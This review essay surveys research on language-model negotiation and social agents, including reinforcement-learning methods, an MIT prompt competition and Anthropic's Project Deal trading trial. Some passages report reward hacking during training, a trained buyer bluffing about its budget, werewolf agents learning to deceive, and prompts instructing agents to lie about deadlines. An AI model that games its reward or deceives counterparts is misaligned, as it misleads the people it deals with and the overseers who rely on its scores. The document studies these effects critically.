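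Yu and colleagues argue that their agent did not hack its reward. Its advantage persisted with five different partner models and five different judge models, and the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ones rose from 0.67 to 0.87. This makes it unlikely that the agent had just exploited a quirk of one judge or one partner. But several judge models may share biases, and a judge whose ratings are all too high by the same amount would have the same correlation with human ratings. The group also points out that the agent could not have outscored GPT-4o on the hard scenarios (7.17 against 6.97, with GPT-4o as the partner) by copying alone. That is true, but a model trained to get high ratings from a particular judge could surpass its teacher on those ratings without being better at the task.

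### One model playing every role

Sotopia-RL trains on one message at a time. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead runs each training conversation to the end. One model, again Qwen2.5-7B, plays both characters. GPT-5 then rates each character on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and the combined score becomes that character's reward. Spreading one reward over every word of a long conversation makes training unstable, so the algorithm first divides the reward among the turns and then divides each turn's share among its words.

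Self-play makes progress hard to measure. If one character wants a high price and the other a low one, improving the model that plays both may not raise the average score. The group therefore had the trained model talk to the original Qwen in 100 conversations, and had Sotopia-RL's agent do the same. GPT-5 scored the self-play model moderately higher than Sotopia-RL's agent on the rewarded dimensions. The lead was larger on five new ratings that were not part of the reward, including empathy and willingness to compromise.

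The new ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same model gave both the ratings and the training rewards. It is also debatable whether willingness to compromise is a skill here, since earlier models often gave in too soon. In one example, a character wants fried chicken, but the friend they are talking to is trying to eat healthily. The trained model proposes fried chicken tonight and promises to come along to a salad bar tomorrow. This may be good negotiating, but the episode ends before the next day, so the judge can give credit for the promise without knowing whether the character keeps it.

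Jiang and colleagues report reward hacking. When an episode ended well, its bad messages were rewarded too, and the small models drifted into repeating their instructions or mixing languages. Training failed without measures to prevent this. The group had GPT-5 check every message, withheld the reward from those that failed the check, and stopped training when too many failed.

Computing the outcome did not remove the problem. The group also trained a model on the party game Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and the rest try to vote them out. The rules decide who won, but one team always wins, even if nobody plays sensibly. With the checks in place, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves win by hiding who they are, so the model had become better at deceiving the other players, as the game requires.

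### Training for shorter conversations

None of these rewards penalizes length, and a judge may rate a long-winded agent higher than a busy person would. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* describes a method that penalizes messages by their word count. For each message that a small "student" model writes, a larger "teacher" model proposes two revisions. One says the same thing in fewer words, while the other may change the plan, for instance by accepting a condition the partner has set. A simulated partner then replies once to the original and once to each revision.

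The method compares the replies indirectly, by calculating how much each one raises the probability the student assigns to the text of its own goal. Among the revisions that meet minimum conditions, it picks the one with the largest gain per token (a word or a piece of one). Using this revision, the teacher marks each token of the student's original message up or down, and the student trains on those marks.

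No judge model supplies any of the rewards. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored only the finished episodes, and the student's goal rating rose from 4.33 to 5.61 over 450 tasks. The gain is therefore less likely than in the earlier cases to come from fitting the student to the judge. However, the student's partner in the test was its own untrained version, which closely resembles its partner in training. The paper also acknowledges that a brief commitment followed by a friendly reply may score well even if it leaves unclear what the two have agreed.

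The student's messages became only slightly shorter, falling from an average of 300 tokens per episode to 281, while the number of turns rose from 13.1 to 14.2. Telling the untrained student to be concise cut its messages to 235 tokens and raised its goal score to 4.69. The method compares better with the runner-up, a form of preference training that reached a goal score of 5.28 but used 436 tokens. However, the runner-up scored much higher on relationships (1.49 against 0.82).

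The researchers also tested Sotopia-RL's published model. Over the same 90 scenarios, it scored 4.79 for its goal, compared with 8.31 in Yu and colleagues' own test. The new test used a different judge, a weaker partner and more pairs of characters, and it is unclear how much each of these contributed to the difference. The model also used 1,104 tokens per episode, nearly four times as many as the untrained student. Training for a judge's rating apparently did nothing to discourage long messages.

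### A price as the reward

Price bargaining needs no judge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer on the formula

*R* = (*B* − *p*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *C* is the seller's cost and *p* is the agreed price. When a deal is possible, this is the buyer's surplus share. An episode without a deal earns 0.

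When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, every deal loses the buyer money. The seller never accepts less than its cost, so the loss is at least as large as the denominator. Rewards cannot go below −1, so any such deal earns exactly −1. An offer above the budget or a message in the wrong format also earns −1 and ends the episode. The buyer therefore always does better by walking away than by overspending.

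The buyer was Qwen3-30B, and an untrained copy of the same model played the seller. A program blocked any sale below cost, so that the buyer could not profit from the seller's mistakes. In each turn, the buyer wrote private reasoning, a message to the seller and a formal move such as an offer of $35. Training used 802 products with real Amazon prices.

During the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open with offers far below its budget. Over the next eight, it opened so low that sellers kept refusing, conversations grew longer and fewer ended in a deal. It then raised its offers, and the share of conversations ending in a deal recovered. From about round 30 it opened lower again, but about 90% of the possible deals still went through, after longer conversations.

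Liu and colleagues give an example in which a buyer has $56 to spend on a beauty product. The untrained buyer opened at $50, received a counter-offer of $60 and went straight to $56, leaving itself no surplus. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and said it could go no higher, although its budget allowed another $26. It got the product for $30. The reward does not distinguish a bluff like this from an honest argument.

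Each buyer then bargained over 128 new products, four times each:

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals, where one was possible | Surplus share in agreed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0.32 | 92% | 33% |
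| Qwen3-235B | 0.11 | 79% | 17% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, over 30 times as many as the trained buyer. The better models close deals equally often but pay different prices, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests with a programmed counterpart.

The trained buyer had an advantage here because it had practised against the same seller. Liu and colleagues also tested it against a seller it had never met, played by GPT-5.4, and its average reward fell to 0.41. That was still more than double the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the new seller. GPT-5.4's reward had fallen by an even larger proportion, so the new seller was tougher. But GPT-5.4 still closed 91% of possible deals, while the trained buyer's rate dropped from 92% to 75%. The trained buyer's low offers seem to have suited the old seller better than the new one.

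The group also instructed the original seller to plead, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost everything. Against these sellers, the trained buyer earned 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.38, 0.13 and about zero. All three sellers are the same familiar model with different instructions, so these results are weaker evidence about new counterparts than the test with GPT-5.4 is.

Liu and colleagues credit the later gains to "sophisticated, multi-turn linguistic persuasion". The evidence for this is thin, because longer conversations and stable deal rates would also result if the buyer had learned which sequence of offers gets this seller to concede, regardless of the wording. Pairing the same offers with plain messages would have separated the two explanations, but the group reports no such test. The buyer also never negotiated with a person, and the 2017 reinforcement-learning system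 lost much of its advantage when it negotiated with people.

### Sellers, and the shape of a good concession

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to act as a seller with several possible buyers. Each buyer has a private budget, makes an opening offer and sees only its own conversation. The seller can't send enough messages to finish bargaining with everyone. With ten buyers, for example, it might be allowed up to five messages per buyer but only 20 in total. It has to find out who can pay the most and still have enough messages left to bargain with that buyer.

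Untrained models, including the strongest, tended to focus on the highest early bid, which is a poor guide because a buyer with a large budget may well open low. The group trained its seller by rewarding it for the surplus in its deals and penalising it for offering or accepting a price below its cost. The seller learned to sound out the buyers and find the more profitable ones, and it captured substantially more surplus than leading untrained models. The group attributes this to both better bargaining and a better choice of buyer. It also reports that the seller's strategies worked on buyers with unfamiliar bargaining styles and budgets, though these buyers were again simulated.

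The buyer's period of deadlock showed that these agents needed to learn more than how to open aggressively. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found the same among models that had received no special training. Five leading models played 15,000 negotiations, each as both buyer and seller against every other. Formal offers were separate from messages, so it was clear which prices were binding.

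The model with the highest surplus share also had the highest deal rate. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then conceded in measured steps until the other side agreed. The most accommodating model had the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate as a buyer. Bergemann and colleagues' explanation is that a seller's gradual concessions reveal what the buyer will pay, while conceding at once reveals nothing. The link between style and success may partly reflect other differences between the models, since there were only five and none was tested with both styles.

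A computed reward can't be misread by a judge, but it teaches a model only the distinctions its designers include. Bergemann and colleagues' training experiments illustrate this limitation. They trained two smaller Qwen3 models to imitate artificial negotiations, then applied reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent. Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss. Liu and colleagues' formula gives 0 for walking away and −1 for accepting a deal at a loss.

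### Better scores without any training

Some of these gains are possible without changing a model's parameters. Chen and colleagues compared direct replies, private reasoning and conversation through a tool interface, which they call *Tool-Mediated Interaction*. Models normally use tools to run a search or a program, and they continue reasoning when the result comes back. Here the model sends each message as a tool call and receives the other party's reply as the tool's result. Its private notes from the second turn are still available in the fifth, whereas in the ordinary reasoning condition they disappear after every message.

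Compared with ordinary reasoning, the results were these:

| Outcome | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Goal score, SOTOPIA's hard tasks | 8.19 to 8.66 | 8.09 to 8.41 |
| Buyer's margin | up by 0.22 | up by 0.14 |
| Bought at or below the target price | 13% to 29% | 7% to 16% |
| Agreement rate as buyer | 92% to 91% | 97% to 95% |
| Average gift from simulated donors | $0.68 to $0.76 | $0.67 to $0.69 |

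Keeping the notes does not fully explain the improvement. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen keep its reasoning in an ordinary conversation, the tool interface still did better on all four main measures: the three scores in the table and a rating of emotional support. Perhaps training on long tasks with tools has taught these models to keep working towards an objective, and the tool format triggers that habit. The models also reasoned more briefly with the tool interface, using 42% to 81.5% fewer tokens per decision.

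Because no models were trained, they could not adapt to a judge or a counterpart. The improvement in prices is therefore good evidence that they pursued their goals better, at least with simulated sellers.

The goal scores are harder to interpret, because the judge gives generous credit for partial success. In one scenario the buyer wants a tile for about $14. With the tool interface, ten of the 30 episodes began with an offer below that, and all ten ended in a purchase at $14.50 to $16. Those episodes had an average goal score of about 8, although every price was above the target. In the weekend-trip scenario, the tool interface produced concrete plans for a later trip in 13 of 15 episodes, against 6 of 15 for Qwen. But the inviter was told to propose a trip for this weekend, and that invitation failed in every condition. A later trip only partly meets that goal, though it may be a sensible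 compromise. Chen and colleagues picked the tile and trip roles because the tool interface had raised the scores for both.

The score of 8.66 doesn't show that models have overtaken people, because it can't be compared with the average of about 6 that people scored on hard SOTOPIA tasks in 2023. The people played a different selection of tasks, with GPT-4 or another person as the partner and the GPT-4 of the time as the judge, while Chen and colleagues used newer models as partners and a different judge. Such changes can matter, since Sotopia-RL's model scored 3.5 points lower when another group changed its judge, partner and pairings, a bigger difference than the gap between 6 and 8.66. To find out whether models have caught up, researchers would have to test people and models in the same scenarios, with the same partners and the same judge.

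The charity appeals produced the weakest of the four results. Qwen's average gift rose by 12%, but DeepSeek's rose by only two cents, about as much as its average varied between repeats of the test. When either model reasoned in the ordinary way, at least 93% of the simulated donors already gave something, which left little room for a better appeal to make a difference. These donors are probably much easier to persuade than people deciding about their own money.

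## An open competition between negotiating agents

Chen and colleagues improved two models' bargaining by changing the format of the conversation. Instructions can also affect bargaining, and they were the only difference between agents in an open competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write a prompt for a negotiating agent, then had every agent bargain with every other. They based the competition on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which experts submitted strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma for two players. The entrants came from over 40 countries, according to a GlobeNewswire press release (2026) announcing the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

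In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. Entrants could then revise their prompts after seeing how their agents had done. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the price of a used chair, the terms of a job and the terms of a rental. Each pair of agents met twice in every scenario, once in each role, so each finalist took part in 392 negotiations per scenario. The two rounds together included 180,098 negotiations.

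All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, with a setting that kept its output fairly predictable. Each agent's instructions first told the model to pretend it was "a clean slate" that had never learned anything about negotiation. In pilot tests, this instruction made the model follow the entrants' advice more closely. The agent's role and the facts of the scenario came next, followed by the entrant's text, which had to work for every role.

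### Four scores that mostly measure one thing

The simplest score is the agreement rate. *Value claimed* is what an agent gained for itself. In the chair scenario, a store would buy the chair from the seller for $40 and sell the buyer a similar one for $120, so the bargaining range was $80. A seller who got $100 claimed $60, or 75% of the range. If the agents didn't agree, the value claimed counted as zero.

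The job and rental negotiations covered several issues that the two sides valued differently, so both could gain by trading concessions. Here an agent's value claimed was the points it earned, up to 3,500, or 500 if the talks failed. *Value created* was the two sides' combined points.

*Subjective value* is the impression that a negotiator leaves on its counterpart. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, had earlier developed a questionnaire to measure it in people, with questions about fairness, the relationship, and satisfaction with the result and the process. In the competition, the agents filled it in about each other. A model's answers need not reflect any experience of being treated well or badly, but the score is still useful if the model answers as a person in the same position would.

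Vaccaro and colleagues tested this on negotiations in which people had filled in the questionnaire themselves. A model with no negotiating prompt read each transcript and answered the same questions in the person's role. Across 228 cases, its ratings correlated with the person's at 0.58, a moderate match that means they shared about a third of their variation. The model and the person both had information on whether there had been a deal, which may explain part of the match. The paper's claim that the agents' ratings "likely reflect genuine psychological dynamics" is stronger than this test supports.

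In the competition itself, the ratings depended mainly on whether there was a deal. After a chair sale, the counterpart's rating was nearly always close to 5.7, with a typical deviation of only 0.15. The overall average of 4.96 and the agreement rate of 68% imply an average of about 3.4 when talks failed. Value created behaved in the same way. Agreements on the job produced about 4,290 joint points almost regardless of who made them, and failures produced 1,000. With an agreement rate of 69%, that predicts an average of

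0.69 × 4,290 + 0.31 × 1,000 ≈ 3,270

and the actual average was 3,267. An agent could therefore rank highly for creating value and for leaving a good impression mainly by closing deals.

### What warmth and dominance did

Psychologists often describe how people treat each other by their *warmth* (being friendly, sympathetic and understanding) and *dominance* (being assertive and advocating for one's own interests). The two are separate, so an agent can be high or low on both. GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, rated each entrant's prompt from 0 to 100 on each quality. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of ratings agreed well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

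These ratings describe the agents' instructions, not what the agents said. They also cover more than tone. GPT-4.5's definition of dominance included bargaining advice on opening offers and on using one's alternatives. Its definition of warmth included advice on improving the counterpart's subjective value, which is one of the scores that warmth was supposed to explain.

In the final round, agents whose prompts were 50 points warmer had an agreement rate about ten percentage points higher. Dominance had no clear effect on the agreement rate. The table gives the other effects of 50 extra points of each quality, calculated from the paper's regressions. A dash means the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

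| Score | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value claimed, table | +$6 | −$6 | – | – |
| Value claimed, chair | +$3 | – | +$3 | +$4 |
| Own points, job | +112 | −33 | – | +28 |
| Own points, rental | +226 | −90 | – | – |
| Joint points, job | +338 | – | – | −7 |
| Joint points, rental | +522 | – | – | −17 |

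Warm agents did better overall because more of their negotiations ended in a deal, though usually on slightly worse terms. Closing more deals also accounted for almost all of their effect on subjective value. An extra 50 points of warmth raised the counterpart's rating by about 0.25 across all chair negotiations, but by only 0.01 in those that ended in a sale. According to the paper's summary, dominant agents claimed more once they reached a deal. This is true of the chair and the job, but not clearly of the table or the rental.

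Comparing only the negotiations that ended in a deal is a little unfair to warm agents. If they closed difficult negotiations that colder agents abandoned, those deals may have had poor terms no matter which agent made them.

Warmth and dominance together explain 1% or less of the variation in prices and points between individual negotiations. They matter more for an agent's average over hundreds of negotiations. In the rental, for instance, the 226 points slightly exceed the standard deviation of the agents' averages (208 points).

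Agents benefited even more from a warm counterpart than from being warm themselves. In the rental negotiation, an agent earned about 325 more points when its counterpart was 50 points higher in warmth, and 228 more when its own warmth was 50 points higher. But within completed rentals, the warm side gave up about 88 points and the other side gained about 84.

The entrants don't seem to have expected these findings. The 157 who submitted prompts in both rounds made them, on average, less warm and more dominant after seeing their first-round results, even though warmth had helped in that round and dominance had not.

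Because the entrants chose how warm to make their agents, warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. One entry, called Loser, consisted of the instruction "Be the worst negotiator possible" and scored zero for both warmth and dominance. As a seller, it asked $200 for the chair and never changed its price. One entry can't explain the results, but a careless prompt is likely to lack advice on rapport as well as other useful advice.

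### A ruthless agent, a therapist and a planner

Vaccaro and colleagues print sample negotiations over a chair for several entries, each playing the seller. One agent, The Art of the Deal, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt included instructions to start with extreme demands, lie about deadlines, issue ultimatums and attack the other side's arguments. The agent asked for $150, and the buyer offered $100 and then $125. The agent said it wouldn't take less than $140, called a further offer of $120 "laughable", and twice mentioned that the store would pay it only $40 for the chair. The buyer left to shop at the store.

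The agent refused $125, which was $85 more than the store would pay. According to GlobeNewswire, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it claimed little value because so many negotiations failed. In this conversation, though, the buyer had good reason to refuse $140 however politely the seller asked, because the store charged $120.

Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt described it as a therapist, not a negotiator, and put building rapport first. But the prompt also instructed it to open with an extreme price, never reveal its own limit, and use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It too began at $150. It expressed sympathy for the buyer's tight budget and asked about their plans for the chair while lowering its price to $135, $130, $128 and finally $126 with a small cushion included, which the buyer accepted.

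GlobeNewswire reports that this agent did well at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and leaving a good impression. The sample is weaker evidence for rapport, because the buyer paid $6 more than the store's price and should have refused. GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed to keep to its own limits, and the first buyer had made the same mistake when it offered $125. The two sellers opened at the same price and received the same best offer. Therapist 2.0 was kinder, but it also lowered its price by $24, while The Art of the Deal went no lower than $140.

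Warmth without firmness was less profitable. Mr. Nice Guy, with 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, asked for only $100. When the buyer mentioned the store's price of $120 and asked for a price closer to that, the agent lowered its price to $90. It sold the chair for $80, claiming half the range, while Therapist 2.0 claimed more than the whole range.

NegoMate won the competition. Its prompt made it write a long analysis before bargaining and told it to keep this analysis from its counterpart. In the analysis, NegoMate ranked its objectives, considered what its counterpart might want, and set an opening position, a plan for concessions, a target and a bottom line. It ranked first for points earned, second for subjective value and third for value created.

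In the sample negotiation, NegoMate planned to accept no less than $100, although its real limit was $40. The buyer opened at $80. NegoMate asked for $120, then $110, and sold at $100, which gave it 75% of the range. The planned minimum kept it from settling for the buyer's $90 offer, but risked losing a buyer who could not pay $100. In one turn, NegoMate mistakenly accepted a $100 offer that the buyer had just replaced with $90, and then asked for $110.

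GPT-4o-mini does not reason privately before it answers unless instructed to. Many newer models do this by default, so NegoMate might lose some of its advantage in a competition between such models. Some other agents used tactics specific to AI systems to extract private information from their counterparts.

### Good negotiation or trained agreeableness

Negotiation researchers have long argued that warmth helps people reach agreement by building trust and encouraging them to share information. Vaccaro and colleagues take their results as a sign that the same is true when AI agents negotiate with each other. Curhan went further in the press release, saying that people who negotiate with an AI agent may still need to "act like a human".

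But every counterpart in the competition was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful and agreeable. Friendly messages may make such a model more likely to agree. Instructing it to be a clean slate can't undo that training, and most of the agents in the sample negotiations thank and praise each other regardless of their prompts.

Another possibility is that the agents' offers affected the results and their wording had little effect. Prompts that emphasise empathy may also lead an agent to ask for less, concede sooner or stay in the conversation longer. Warm agents' deals had worse terms, which fits this explanation. The idea that warm agents learned more about what the other side wanted has less support. They asked more questions, but their deals created no more joint value than other agents' deals. This is a weak test, however, because nearly all agreements in a scenario created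 about the same total value.

Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, ran a tournament between five models and recorded binding offers separately from messages, which helps to distinguish yielding from friendliness. All five models had the same instructions, which advised them to open aggressively. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accommodating buyer, closed only 86% of possible deals and took 24% of the surplus in them. OpenAI's o3, which conceded the least as a buyer, closed 98% and took 47%. Yielding quickly therefore did not bring Gemini more deals, and the higher agreement rate of warm agents may have had a cause other than yielding.

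The pattern among sellers was different. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded the least and reached a deal least often (92% of the time), while o3 opened at three times its cost, conceded the fastest, reached a deal 96% of the time, and captured 77% of the surplus.

Bergemann and colleagues found that models can give in to pressure as well as to friendliness. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When the seller was another copy of o3 or one of the other two models, it almost never sold to o3 at a loss.

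Warmth may help newer models less than it helped in the competition. About a third of the final-round negotiations failed, although prompts like The Art of the Deal's, rather than the model, probably caused some of those failures. Most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested already closed nearly every possible deal, so warmth could hardly raise their agreement rate but might still get them worse terms. Models have also improved at bargaining generally. *PieArena* (2026) reports performance at the level of business-school students on the kind of cases those students practise with.

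To find out why warmth helped, researchers could have a program set the seller's opening price, its concessions and the point at which it leaves. A model would only write the messages around those offers, in a warm, neutral or cold style chosen at random. If all three styles closed equally many deals, the advantage in the competition must have come from the offers. If the warm style still closed more, researchers could repeat the test with people as buyers, using the same offers and messages. A similar effect on people would mean that warmth helps in negotiation generally, while a much larger effect on models would point to their training. Researchers could test the training explanation directly by comparing versions of one model that had received more or less training to be agreeable.

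The Program on Negotiation, a consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts, describes an experiment in which pairs of people negotiate by chat and a model suggests messages to some of them. Those people are randomly assigned suggestions that aim for warmth, dominance or only fluent wording. Comparing the warmth and fluency groups separates the effect of a warm manner from that of better writing. But the suggestions can also change what people offer, so the experiment would still need to record the offers separately.

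In another part of the competition, people negotiated with the entrants' agents. An early version of the paper reports 1,550 such negotiations by 259 people, or about eight for each of the 197 finalists. The organisers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 per agent.

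## Project Deal: agents trading their users' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which agents bargained over things that people owned. An agent that sold too cheaply could therefore cause its user a real loss, unlike in the MIT competition, where the chair and table were imaginary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the trial for a week in December 2025 with 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards, each person received a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent.

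Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then traded in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, where they took turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language with no set procedure. Once trading began, participants could not step in, and agents did not consult them before agreeing to a deal.

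### Four markets with the same people and goods

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people handed over the goods their agents had sold in it. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models had differed, only after completing a survey about the results of all four.

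Because models were assigned at random, people with better goods were no more likely than others to get Opus. Many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings and instructions, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model. The same goods were also for sale in all the parallel markets, which let Anthropic compare what an item sold for with each model as the seller.

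One such item was a lab-grown ruby. Opus asked $60 for it, several buyers bid against each other, and it sold for $65. Haiku asked $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35. The asking prices already differed by $20. The final $30 difference is about eight times the average for items that each model sold once in the mixed markets.

### What the stronger model earned

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The table shows how Opus compared with Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

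| Outcome | Difference with Opus | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant, mixed markets | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold, mixed markets | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Sale price of 44 items that each model sold once, mixed markets | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Price when selling, all markets | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying, all markets | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

These are small sums, but the median price was only $12 and the mean $20.05. The average participant took part in between five and six deals, so two more deals is a large difference. A gain of around $2.50 on each deal would come to about $14 per person.

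The price advantage depends on having a weaker counterpart, since every extra dollar for a seller comes from a buyer. Adding the two price estimates suggests that two Opus agents would settle within about 25 cents of the price two Haiku agents would reach. Better agents may not increase the total number of deals either. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199, although one of those three was also all Opus, so the comparison isn't clean. In the mixed markets, Opus agents may simply have reached willing buyers and sellers before Haiku agents did.

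If the advantage is mostly relative, it matters who has the better agent. According to the Russian news outlet The Insider, Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition, thinks agents could give skilled representation to people who could never afford a professional negotiator. In her view, they could instead widen inequality if mainly wealthy people have the strongest models.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus agents found better opportunities, the price estimates may overstate how much the model itself affected prices. However, finding a buyer who will pay more is also a bargaining skill, as it was for the seller that Liu and colleagues trained to deal with several buyers.

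Opus sellers received a simple average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. Anthropic estimates that changing the buyer's model changes the price of the same item by only $2.45, so much of the gap probably comes from Haiku buyers having bought different things.

### A worse deal that seemed just as fair

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also ranked the four sets of things their agents had bought and sold. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one.

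The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* (2026) adds that the losers "don't even notice", which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Of the 28 people, 17 preferred the Opus result. About 14 would have preferred it if the model had no effect on preferences, and chance could easily explain the difference. But with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer it for the difference to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for the better agent. Anthropic says that it didn't design the experiment to study this question closely.

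The fairness averages could also hide a difference if participants thought one end of the scale stood for the buyer and the other for the seller, because Haiku's poor sales and poor purchases would then cancel out. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, and they too showed no clear difference.

Someone might not object to a worse deal because it can still leave them better off than no deal. Suppose the ruby's owner would have taken $30 for it and the buyer values it at $70. At $35 both gain from the sale, even though the seller has captured only an eighth of the bargaining range. To know that her agent did badly, she would need to know what a different agent could have got.

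Participants in Project Deal had some of this information, because they saw the results of all four markets before answering. But the results differed in goods as well as prices, and getting something you like can easily outweigh losing a few dollars. People using an agent in an ordinary market would see only one result, so they would probably find a weak agent even harder to notice. On the other hand, none of Haiku's deals were carried out, because the goods in the mixed markets never changed hands, and people might look harder at a price after paying it.

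A developer that scored its agents by user satisfaction would have rated these two models about equally and missed Opus's advantage in deals and prices. Training on that score would barely reward an agent for bargaining for a better price, as long as its users were content. Counterparts' impressions were a similarly weak measure in the MIT competition, because they barely varied once there was a deal.

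Two other scores would have shown the difference. One is the surplus share, which researchers can compute afterwards if they record the user's reservation price before the agent starts. The other is a comparison with the results of a second agent given the same user's instructions, as in the parallel markets. The second method works even when users can't state an exact limit.

Prices don't measure everything users want, though. One participant, Mark, told Claude that he didn't want his colleagues to think of him as a haggler and that he wanted to help people take up hobbies. If his agent sold something cheaply, it may have been doing what he asked. Another participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. That would have been a bad purchase even at a bargain price, and only asking him would reveal the mistake.

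### Asking for a tougher agent

Unlike Mark, some participants wanted an aggressive agent. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. To find out whether such requests helped, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had made them.

Aggressive sellers' items were not clearly more likely to sell. The items that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid about 56 cents more than others, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

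Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the style people requested. The evidence on style is weaker because participants chose it themselves. People who wanted a tough agent may also have owned more valuable things, which would justify adjusting for their higher asking prices. But a high asking price can also be part of bargaining hard, as it was for the ruby, and adjusting for it then removes some of the effect Anthropic was trying to measure.

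The agents did follow instructions about manner. One participant, Rowan, asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent played the part, wiping away tears while bargaining for a folding bicycle that needed repair. The seller's agent asked for $75, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. This is only one conversation, but two agents splitting the difference would have reached the same price without the persona.

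In the MIT competition, by contrast, agents with warmer prompts closed noticeably more deals. Its entrants wrote whole strategies, some very extreme, while most people in Project Deal had only a short interview to describe a style. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents affects performance.

### One company's staff and one developer's models

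Anthropic calls Project Deal a pilot and notes that its participants chose to take part. They were also Anthropic employees testing their own company's product, and they traded with colleagues they would meet to exchange the goods. The 46% who said they would pay for such a service are therefore a poor guide to what the public would do.

The stakes were low because people were selling things they wanted to get rid of, and the $100 was a gift. Users might check an agent's work much more carefully if it were negotiating their salary or rent. The agents also had little reason to be hostile, because Anthropic did not design the market to be especially competitive. In a more competitive market, a company's agent might try to trick a customer's agent into revealing its limit or making an unwanted purchase.

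All the agents were Claude models, and Claude also conducted the interviews and classified the requested styles. Opus and Haiku were Anthropic's strongest and smallest models, so two rival companies' best models might differ by much less. In no market did people bargain for themselves, so the trial can show that Opus got better prices than Haiku, but not that either did better than the owners would have.

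Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits if people believe that agents can trade for them and that a stronger model is worth having. However, it published its regression results, including several that found no significant effect, and the finding that customers may not notice a weak agent doesn't obviously promote its product. An independent trial with several developers' models would still be more convincing.

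### Swapping books, and loyalty to one user

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel that involved no money. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a five-minute chat about their reading tastes. Their Claude agents then tried to swap the books on an open trading floor so that everyone would go home with one they would enjoy.

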